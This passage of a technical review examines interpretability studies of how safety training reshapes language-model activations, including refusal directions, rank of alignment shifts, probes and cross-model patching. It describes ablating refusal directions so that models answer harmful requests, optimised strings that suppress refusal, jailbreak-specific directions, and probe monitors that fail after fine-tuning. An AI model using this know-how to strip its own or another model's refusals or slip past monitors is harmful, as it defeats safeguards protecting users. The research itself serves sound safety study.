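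They then fine-tuned five chat models on each dataset: two versions of Llama-2, two of Llama-3 and one of Phi-3. To find the layers where fine-tuning mattered most, they restored a few adjacent layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much the model's error on the task rose. Across the 25 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a layer's CKA score and this rise ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Fine-tuning usually mattered most in the layers that had rearranged the prompts most beforehand.

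The correlations probably overstate the evidence. Both measures cover several neighbouring layers, so adjacent values are not independent, and any shared trend with depth would produce a strong correlation by itself. The correlation was much weaker in the base version of Llama-2-7B, from −0.31 to 0.15, which is evidence against depth being the whole explanation. The weaker result also limits the method's relevance here, because alignment training starts from a base model, and CKA predicted where fine-tuning changes the already aligned model but not the base one.

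Liu and colleagues also report that freezing the critical layers reduced the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40%, while training only those layers reduced task error faster than training other layers. These layers appear important for adaptation in general. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the change points at layers 8 to 14 fall inside the published safety layers, 6 to 14, although the datasets covered general instructions, mathematics and question answering and did not contrast harmful with harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues removed the three largest components of variation at a change point, the model began to discuss each option in a multiple-choice question before answering. Removing the three largest components at layer 6 or 20 did not affect the final answers.

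The overlap suggests that the safety layers may not be specific to safety. If the last token's activation changes most in these layers whatever the prompt, the curves for many other pairs of topics might also diverge there. Comparing cooking questions with sports questions would test this.

### Probes trained on meaningless labels

Frank (2026) ran controls of this kind on probes in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Frank used 24 prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. In nine open-weight models, a probe separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at every layer tested. In Qwen3-8B, probes also separated food from technology, science from history and geography from music with 100% accuracy. When Frank assigned the political labels at random, accuracy was still 100% from layer 3 onwards.

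The probes were scored on the same prompts they were trained on, and these scores are almost inevitable with so few prompts and so many dimensions. On a flat page, a straight line can separate three points under any labelling, provided they are not in a row, but it cannot do this for every labelling of four points. In d dimensions, the limit is d + 1 points. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a probe can fit almost any labelling of 48 prompts.

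Testing on prompts the probe has not seen removes this advantage. Accuracy for probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% on these prompts, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over. For the real labels, Frank used a harder test, training on five political topics and testing on the sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. The activations therefore contain a signal shared by the political topics, not only a separate one for each.

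The exact percentages are less reliable, because each test set held only two to eight prompts and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the scores. When accuracy was averaged over layers between 40% and 75% of the way through the network, instead of taken from the best layer, it fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% in Phi-4-mini. In the other six models, it fell by at most six points.

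### The same signal with different behaviour

Frank also compared four of these models by their answers to political prompts in Chinese. People labelled 32 answers from each model, and an answer could receive more than one label:

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Best layer | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 26 of 28 | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
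| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 22 of 28 | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 12 of 40 | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 30 of 32 | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini had identical probe scores, but one mostly produced propaganda and the other mostly evaded the question, so probe accuracy did not indicate which a model would do. The comparison is inexact because the probes used different prompts from those that produced the answers. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes the political signal as highly decodable at mid-depth, but in three of the four models it was most decodable in the last quarter of the network. The paper then uses patching to look for attention heads that turn detection into refusal, which it calls gates and amplifiers.

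Lee and colleagues similarly found that individual models largely kept the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts after being fine-tuned until they almost never refused. They trained probes on the aligned models and applied the same probes again after fine-tuning. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the probes still had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995, and they beat the word-frequency classifier in 67.

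The probes' original cut-offs fared worse, classifying no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 cases, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction. A monitor with a fixed cut-off can therefore fail even when its scores still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### What decodability can establish

A successful probe shows that information is available at a particular layer and token position, in a form that a later layer could read with a weighted sum. Tests on held-out categories and comparisons with word counts help establish what that information is. If harmfulness is readable at layer 9, the computation that made it readable happened at or before that layer. A probe's failure at layer 8 does not show that the computation happened at layer 9, because layer 8 may already hold the information at an earlier token position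 or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A probe cannot show that a model uses the information it finds, as Vig and colleagues objected, because that depends on later layers. Suppose two models both produce the activation (2, 3) at layer 15, where the first number encodes harmfulness. Later layers set the refusal logit to four times the first number in one model and four times the second number in the other. If the layer-15 activations match on every prompt, any probe of that layer will perform identically on both models. Setting the first number to zero reveals the difference, because the refusal logit drops from 8 to 0 in the first model and stays at 12 in the second.

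A signal in a model's activations can be used to filter training data, or to monitor the model, even if the model itself does not use that signal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations from "safety-sensitive" layers to find apparently harmless training examples that would weaken a model's safety. Removing those examples reduced the damage fine-tuning did to safety.

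## How many directions the shift occupies

Researchers count the directions behind alignment in two ways. Some search an aligned model for directions that turn refusal on or off. Others subtract the base model's activations from the aligned model's and measure the rank of the difference. The two counts can differ because a model may respond to a push along a direction that alignment training never changed, and training may change directions unrelated to refusal.

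### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions as differences of means, as in the three-number example at the start. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference in mean activations at every layer and every token the chat format adds after the instruction, which gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

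The experiment covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction eliminated most of these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. General damage to the models does not explain the lost refusals, because removing the direction from the largest model of each family changed scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness did fall in these models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

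The effect of removing the direction depended on the model and its system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a second set of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B showed no such gap, at 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. Something outside the chosen direction therefore seems able to sustain refusal in Llama-2.

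Arditi and colleagues picked each direction for its effects, so their result shows that such a direction exists, and they call it an existence proof. It does not show whether other directions would work as well, or what the chosen direction represents, which they say could be harm or danger instead of refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for those other directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for vectors that passed both of the tests above, and penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, single directions found this way controlled refusal about as well as differences of means, and the loss of truthfulness was 40% smaller on average.

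The search also found whole regions of refusal directions, which take the form of cones:

cone = all vectors λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λ is at least 0 and they are not all 0

The b's are perpendicular unit vectors. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. The λ's cannot be negative because pushing backwards along a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and measured how well removing each one suppressed refusal.

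They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in the cone worked much less well as they added dimensions, so five is not an exact count. This decline was faster in smaller Qwen 2.5 models. A larger model may have room for more directions because its residual stream is wider, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter version against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

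### When two directions are independent

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but can change it in later layers, which process the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

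They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions, λ and μ, are representationally independent if these equations hold at every layer l under study:

cos(x(l), λ) = cos(x(l) after removing μ, λ)

cos(x(l), μ) = cos(x(l) after removing λ, μ)

Here x(l) is the activation at layer l, and the removal applies to that layer and all earlier ones. Removing either direction must therefore leave the other as strong as before at every layer.

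Wollschläger and colleagues penalised departures from these equations and so found several directions nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Removing any one of them suppressed refusal more than removing a random direction did, though those found later in the search had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the difference of means did. Removing several differences of means from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

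Gradient descent could find directions that no prompt ever activates, so the researchers tested whether prompts can affect the first independent direction. They optimised strings of text that suppressed it when added to harmful prompts. The model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction itself, which suggests that prompts can affect at least this direction.

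The evidence from Wollschläger and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers in its activation is above 4. A harmful prompt gives (3, 3), so the model refuses. Setting either number to zero leaves the other at 3, so the sum falls to 3 and the refusal stops. Adding 3 to either number of a harmless activation, (1, 1), raises the sum to 5 and causes a refusal. In a real activation with thousands of other entries, removing one number would barely change the other direction's cosine with the activation, so the two directions would count as independent even though the model uses only their sum, which is a single direction.

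The way they trained the directions adds to the doubt. They optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms can be.

### Different reasons for refusing

A model may also refuse because it lacks information or cannot do what the user asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed one direction for each of its 11 categories of refusal, and the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma-2-9B, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless prompts.

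*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* interprets this as a single control reached through different directions. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because differences between the directions can't show up when the model refuses almost everything. A more informative sweep over weaker settings showed the same overall trade-off between the two kinds of refusal, though refusals rose somewhat more gradually with directions from non-safety categories.

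The directions did change how the model refused. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI, while one derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar split. Adding its knowledge direction made the model cite a lack of knowledge when refusing, and adding its safety direction made it cite safety.

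Removing directions gave less uniform results. After *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed the safety direction, models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the non-safety categories. A direction computed from prompts in all 11 categories was more general, and removing it stopped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Refusals therefore seem to share a component, with further components that depend on the reason for refusing.

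Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to control each kind of refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions at which control stops improving, where control includes both inducing and suppressing the behaviour. Safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had a steering dimensionality of one.

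Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse every request, however harmless. The safety direction did little to suppress these refusals. Removing five directions derived from general refusals also had little effect in Llama, and it made Qwen's answers incoherent. This does not establish that general refusal needs more than five directions, because the general directions were taken from the end of a completed answer, whereas the safety directions were taken from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. By the end of the answer, the refusal has already been written, so the relevant signal may be weak or absent.

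### More directions in larger reasoning models

The one-direction result also holds less well in some newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before answering. Removing the difference-of-means direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 20% to 80% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 0% to 7% in the 8-billion model and from 0% to 6% in the 14-billion model. Removing three directions found by another method raised the share to 62% in the 8-billion model but only 17% in the 14-billion model. Removing up to ten random directions did not reduce refusals in either of these two larger models.

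Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough in an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Winninger chose which layers to alter based on how well a classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts at each layer. This choice may have weakened the intervention, because the best layers for reading a property are often not the best for changing it.

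The extra directions also failed one of the two tests for a refusal direction, which is whether adding it induces refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the first direction induced refusal reliably. Adding the second did so on some prompts but soon made the output nonsensical, and adding the others had little or no effect. The extra directions may carry information that supports refusal without being able to trigger it. Winninger leaves open whether the asymmetry reflects the model or a flaw in the experiment.

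### Dominant and secondary directions in a training shift

These studies all compare prompts within an aligned model. Pan and colleagues instead compared a model's activations before and after safety training. They used either example refusals or DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. Because the starting model was already aligned, the shift in activations reflects only this additional training.

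They fitted a linear map to the change at each layer:

h_after ≈ W h_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix, I, and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues therefore applied SVD to W − I, which describes how the shift depends on the prompt. Any part of the shift that is the same for every prompt goes into b, so it does not count towards the rank.

After training on example refusals, the effective rank of the shift was 1 in each of the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 of 32, and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, the rank kept rising through to the last layer. The researchers suggest that DPO's pairs of preferred and rejected answers lead to more varied outputs.

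The direction with the largest singular value predicted refusal accurately in later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse. Components taken from the trained model's activations, without comparison with the earlier model, failed to predict refusal. Chaudhury's rank-4 reconstruction uses components of this kind, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

The smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. At layer 14, the second direction responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. The sixth responded to an imaginary scenario combined with an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, I'm happy to help", which is typical of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method.

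Pan and colleagues based these descriptions partly on a single handmade prompt, but they tested the sixth direction by removing it. The model then stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other kinds of jailbreak. As in the earlier example with three prompts, keeping only the directions that explain the most variance could therefore discard the one that matters for a whole class of prompts.

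### Measuring the shift from base to aligned model

The shift from a base model to its aligned version is harder to measure, because the two models normally receive different inputs. The aligned model's input is formatted with a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark the user's turn and the start of the model's answer. The base model receives plain text. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of formatting.

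Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters. The starting point is a matrix with one column for each prompt:

M = [h_aligned(x₁) − h_base(x₁), …, h_aligned(x_n) − h_base(x_n)]

If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its singular values in descending order, the effective rank is:

rank_ε(M) = the smallest k for which σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ (1 − ε) × (the sum of all σ²)

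Nakamura sets ε to 0.05, which gives the 95% threshold from earlier. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their instruction-tuned versions, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. It recorded activations at the last prompt token and calculated four versions of the matrix:

| Version | What it contains for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Naive | Aligned model with template, minus base model without |
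| Template-controlled | Aligned model with template, minus base model with the same template |
| Within-aligned | Aligned model with template, minus aligned model without |
| Difference-in-differences | Template-controlled shift on a harmful prompt, minus the average template-controlled shift on harmless prompts |

The within-aligned version shows the effect of formatting alone. The other three give these results for harmful prompts, averaged over layers. The cosine compares each matrix's leading direction with the refusal direction:

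| Version | Effective rank: Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Cosine: Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46, 34, 34 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 12, 17, 16 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 41, 43, 59 | 0.77, 0.86, 0.50 |

Giving both models the template cut the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Differences in the last token probably account for much of this reduction. A templated prompt usually ends in the same marker, whereas plain text ends in a token from the prompt, which varies. The naive matrix therefore compares the aligned model at a fixed marker with the base model at a variety of words, which adds variation unrelated to alignment.

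### Why template control does not recover the refusal direction

The template-controlled matrix still includes the changes that alignment makes on every prompt, such as preparing to answer as an assistant. Suppose alignment shifts every prompt by (10, 0, 0) and adds (0, 3, 0) on harmful prompts. The total shift on a harmful prompt is then (10, 3, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with the harm-specific part, so the leading direction is mostly the shared shift. Subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 3, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the harm-specific part.

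The same subtraction explains why the difference-in-differences matrix has a higher rank. The shared shift is large and points in one direction, so it accounts for most of the variance when it is included, and a few directions are enough to reach 95%. Without it, variation between prompts makes up more of the total. The figures of 12, 17 and 16 therefore describe the whole alignment shift on harmful prompts, and the part specific to those prompts is spread over more directions.

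The high cosines are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging the difference-in-differences matrix over the harmful prompts gives:

(aligned model's harmful mean − its harmless mean) − (base model's harmful mean − its harmless mean)

The first bracket is the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues define it, so the result resembles that direction to some extent by construction. If the base model hardly separates the two kinds of prompt, the second bracket is small and the result must point close to the refusal direction. If the base model separates them along the same direction but less strongly, the subtraction shortens the vector without turning it. The leading singular direction need not equal this average, but it will be close when the average dominates the matrix. The cosines confirm that the subtraction removes the shared shift, but they are not independent evidence that alignment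 encodes refusal along one direction.

The choice of prompts also affects both brackets. Nakamura compared requests to do something harmful with harmless factual questions, so the prompts differ in form as well as in harmfulness. Such differences can be large. Lee and colleagues' word-frequency classifier separated a similar pair of prompt sets almost perfectly.

### How low the corrected rank is

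A rank of 12 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or of 16 or 17 in one of 3,584, is clearly low. More prompts would probably not change the rank much, since at a middle layer of Llama it was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. But the rank depends heavily on the threshold. In the middle layers, lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the rank to 1 in Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 in Qwen, so the same data could support a claim of one direction or of more than a dozen.

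The averages also hide large differences between layers. In Qwen, the rank was 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24.

Most of the concentration comes from the average shift. When Nakamura subtracted the harmful prompts' own average from every column (centring), the effective rank rose to 78 in Llama, 76 in Gemma and 80 in Qwen. Alignment thus moves all the harmful prompts a long way in one common direction, and each of them a shorter way in directions that differ between prompts. With 200 prompts, the centred matrix has a rank of at most 199, and the tests with fewer prompts cover only the uncentred matrix. The centred figures might therefore rise with a larger sample.

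This helps reconcile Nakamura's results with the others. A study that averages over prompts will find the common direction and miss the rest. Pan and colleagues' method excludes any constant shift, so it can find directions that respond to particular kinds of prompt. But the two sets of ranks are not directly comparable, because one study measured the effect of additional training on jailbreaks and the other measured the full change from base to aligned model.

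### Variance and causal effect

To test whether the low-rank part of the shift affects behaviour, Nakamura removed the top three directions of the template-controlled matrix from a band of middle layers in each aligned model. As a control, the study removed three random directions from the same layers. The table shows how many of 100 new harmful prompts each model refused:

| Model | Nothing removed | Top three directions removed | Three random directions removed |
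|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 54% | 95% |

The top directions mattered more than random ones in all three models, but to very different degrees. Removing the first direction alone eliminated refusals in Gemma. Qwen's refusal rate fell to 6% only after about ten directions were removed, and Llama still refused 10% of prompts after 20 were removed.

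Removing random directions is a limited control. The first direction of the template-controlled matrix is mostly the shift shared by harmful and harmless prompts, so removing it may disrupt the model's general behaviour as an assistant. Removing a random direction would not cause comparable disruption, because it holds little of the model's activity. Refusals also disappear when a model stops producing sensible answers, so a lower refusal rate does not show that the model is complying. A stronger control would remove directions that have equally high variance but no connection to safety.

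In Llama, the order of the directions by variance did not match their order by effect. Removing the first alone reduced refusals from 97% to 84%. Removing the second alone left them at 99%, and removing the third, fourth or fifth alone left them at 94%. Joint removal did not have a steadily increasing effect either:

| Directions removed from Llama | Refusals | Refusals with random directions removed |
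|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% |

The rise from 80% to 92% means that removing two more directions restored some refusals. Those directions may have been suppressing refusal, like the attention heads that push a model away from the right answer in studies of name completion. The sample is small, and counting refusals by keywords adds some error. A check of 150 Llama answers found seven that contained a refusal phrase but gave harmful content anyway. Even so, a 12-percentage-point rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that each successive direction contributes a little less to refusal.

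Singular values measure how far activations move along a direction. The effect on behaviour also depends on how strongly later layers respond to that movement, which singular values do not measure. The sixth direction in Pan and colleagues' study was small but essential for one class of prompts, and the second direction in Llama was large but had almost no effect on refusal. An experimenter who keeps directions until they explain 95% of the variance could therefore discard directions that affect behaviour and keep some that barely do.

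### Low rank outside safety

The strongest objection to using low rank as evidence about alignment is that many other things are low-rank too. Nakamura repeated the measurement in Llama and Gemma for two distinctions unrelated to safety, English versus French text and questions versus statements. The effective ranks were about 32 to 35 in Llama, compared with 12 for safety, and about 31 to 37 in Gemma, compared with 17 for safety.

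The shift on harmless prompts was also low-rank, at about 24 directions in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. The safety shift was more concentrated by a factor of 2.7 in Llama and 1.9 in Gemma, but in Qwen alignment shifted harmless questions in almost as few directions as harmful requests. All these figures are far smaller than the thousands of dimensions available. If language models represent most concepts along a few directions, we learn little about safety from finding that a safety-related change is low-rank.

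The remaining difference could come from how varied the prompts are. Harmful requests of the kind Nakamura used tend to be alike in form, and an aligned model refuses nearly all of them, while harmless questions call for many different answers. Measuring the rank on prompts that all require some other standard reply, such as a request for clarification, would help show whether safety contributes to the difference.

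### Low rank as a product of repetitive refusals

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers evidence for an explanation of this kind. Developers train models on refusals that often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Let r be the first token of a refusal in the training data. At the final layer, the gradient of the training loss for that token is:

g = −w_r + Wp

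Here w_r is the output vector for token r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each token. Training moves activations roughly against the gradient, towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt in that same direction, whatever the topic.

Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the earlier example, where the squared singular values are 125 and 1, the stable rank is 126/125, or about 1.01. For a table that records only which token begins each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", and 4 if they are split equally among four opening tokens.

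In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the average activation on harmless ones had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Simulated training steps on refusals changed activations with similar stable ranks, and at a middle layer the average change pointed along the refusal direction. For steps on non-refusals, it pointed the opposite way. The base model rarely refused and had no working refusal direction, but the first stage of alignment training produced both refusals and a working direction.

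Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and compared versions that had each just reached a refusal rate of at least 60%. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer refusals. The experiment is small, and Labunets did not test removing several directions at once. But it suggests that refusal is low-rank partly because of the wording of the training data, and that developers could change this without changing which requests the model refuses.

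### What low rank adds

When the effective rank is low, a small set of directions describes most of what alignment changed at a layer, which gives researchers a short list of candidates for causal tests. Low rank also bears on the brittleness of safety training, because if a few directions hold 95% of the shift, an intervention confined to them could in principle undo 95% of it. Nakamura points out that the naive measurement would overstate the number of directions involved by a factor of two to four. How much refusal would survive such an intervention has to be measured separately, and the result differed in each of the three models in the removal experiment.

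The rank of the shift does not indicate where or how the model computes it. Many attention heads and MLPs in different layers could interact in complicated ways and still write their result along one direction. The shift measured just after them could then have rank 1, and the matrix would not show how many components were involved.

Rank can be misleading even as a measure of brittleness. Nakamura trained small networks (128 hidden units) to follow a simple safety rule and varied how strongly they were rewarded for spreading the resulting shift over more directions. Two reward strengths produced an effective rank of about 51. When Nakamura removed the top 40 directions, the networks trained with the weaker reward still followed the rule every time, but those trained with the stronger reward followed it only 10% of the time.

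## Patching between base and aligned models

Cross-model patching can test whether an activation shift causes aligned behaviour, which cannot be inferred from the shift's size and rank. Researchers first used the method on a skill largely unrelated to safety.

### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

In the object-tracking task from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, the model reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must complete "Box F contains the". There are seven boxes, so guessing gives 14% accuracy.

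Before copying anything between models, the researchers used path patching to find the attention heads that do this in the original model. They found 90 heads and pruned them to 72, which fall into four groups. Structure reader heads seem to gather information about each part of the list. Position detector heads locate the right object, and position transmitter heads carry its position to the last token. Value fetcher heads then use that position to look up the object's name.

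The researchers ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Original model | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

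The original circuit survived fine-tuning, since random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. Its score also rose, but that accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained and 6 of the 16 that FLoat-7B gained. A new search in these two models found circuits of about 175 heads that contained most of the original one. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the old heads and added new ones to the circuit.

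This complicates the cross-model result, in which copying the value fetcher heads' outputs into the original model closed the whole gap. Those outputs also reflect improvements in earlier heads, so the patch was applied at a point where the benefits of training combine. The study also provides little evidence about alignment, because Vicuna-7B, the only chat model, was barely better than the original, so there was almost no gain to explain.

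### What post-training keeps and changes

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on example answers alone (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and with fully trained Instruct versions. To study factual knowledge, they patched between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and mapped the layers and tokens where a patch changed the model's answer from false to true.

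In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlations show agreement on the strongest locations but provide little evidence about weak ones.

States patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but states patched in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training kept the old representations usable and added new ones, which the base model may be unable to read.

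Directions gave a similar picture for truthfulness but not for refusal. The base model's truthfulness direction changed the Instruct model's true-or-false answers about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Its refusal direction hardly worked:

| Source of the refusal direction used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful prompts refused after removing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
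|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Their results for the SFT model are less clear-cut, because adding the base model's direction to it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 85%. The SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, so differences in training data could explain why the two models' results differ.

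These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that base models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A base model can represent this distinction without using the direction that its aligned version uses to refuse.

### Chaudhury's layer-by-layer experiment

Chaudhury applied cross-model patching to human preferences, using Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version. The test set was 80 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless–Honest dataset, each with an answer that people preferred (y⁺) and one they rejected (y⁻). For a prompt x, the margin is:

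Δ log p = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Chaudhury copied the Instruct model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. Most of the increase came from the middle of the 16 layers, and the early and late layers had little effect.

Chaudhury also copied activations from the base model into the Instruct model. This changed the margin very little, which Chaudhury takes as evidence that alignment information flows in one direction. Replacing the base model's activations with random noise, or with its own activations, had almost no effect. When Chaudhury mixed the two models' activations, the margin rose as the Instruct model's share increased. The Instruct model's activations on preferred answers raised the margin, and its activations on rejected answers lowered it.

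Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect of patching from the size of the activation shift at each layer. It chooses the coefficients w that minimise:

‖Y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

Y contains the patching effects, X contains the sizes of the shifts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated in a single mid-layer bottleneck.

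### Problems with the bottleneck

The reverse patch is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck at layer 8. If aligned behaviour had to pass through the state at that layer, replacing the state with the base model's should have removed the behaviour, but the Instruct model's margin barely changed. Taken at face value, the two patches suggest that the Instruct model's early layers are enough to raise the margin when the base model's late layers follow, and that its late layers are enough to maintain the margin when they start from the base model's state.

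The small effect in late layers is also puzzling. Whole-state patches are cumulative, so a patch after the last layer should almost reproduce the Instruct model's margin. Either the patches replaced less than the whole state, or the Instruct model's margin was hardly higher than the base model's.

A small gap is plausible. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs. A small gap would also explain why the reverse patch did so little, since there would be little to remove. But the mid-layer patches would then have pushed the base model's margin past the Instruct model's, which restoring alignment should not do. Recovery scores would distinguish these possibilities, but Chaudhury reports only raw changes in the margin.

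The regression gives little support to layer 8 either. Its coefficient is negative, so prompts with a larger shift at layer 8 gained less from patching. The coefficient is also small. Chaudhury standardised the shift sizes but not the patching effects, so a shift one standard deviation larger predicts a gain only 0.18 lower, compared with an average effect of about 160 reported for the low-rank test. The 15 zero coefficients do not rule out the other layers, because LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest. Shift sizes in neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, since each layer's state contains most of the previous one.

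An average effect of 160 is suspiciously large. If it is a change in log-probability, as the formula implies, the patch multiplied the odds in favour of the preferred answer by about 10⁶⁹. Differences in answer length could produce such a number, because the margin sums log-probabilities over all tokens without adjusting for length. If a patch lowered the log-probability of every token by 2 and the rejected answers were 80 tokens longer on average, the margin would rise by 160 with no change in preference.

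Replacing a whole state with noise also makes the text less likely, so the noise control should have revealed this problem. Its near-zero effect is hard to reconcile with either explanation. The other control, copying the base model's activations into itself, must give zero if the code works. A more useful control would copy activations from a version of the base model fine-tuned on something unrelated to human preferences.

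The test with preferred and rejected answers has a different weakness, because activations computed while a model reads an answer also encode its wording. Copying them could make the answer more likely even if the source model had no preference for it. Repeating the test with the base model's own activations on the same answers would show how much of the effect comes from wording.

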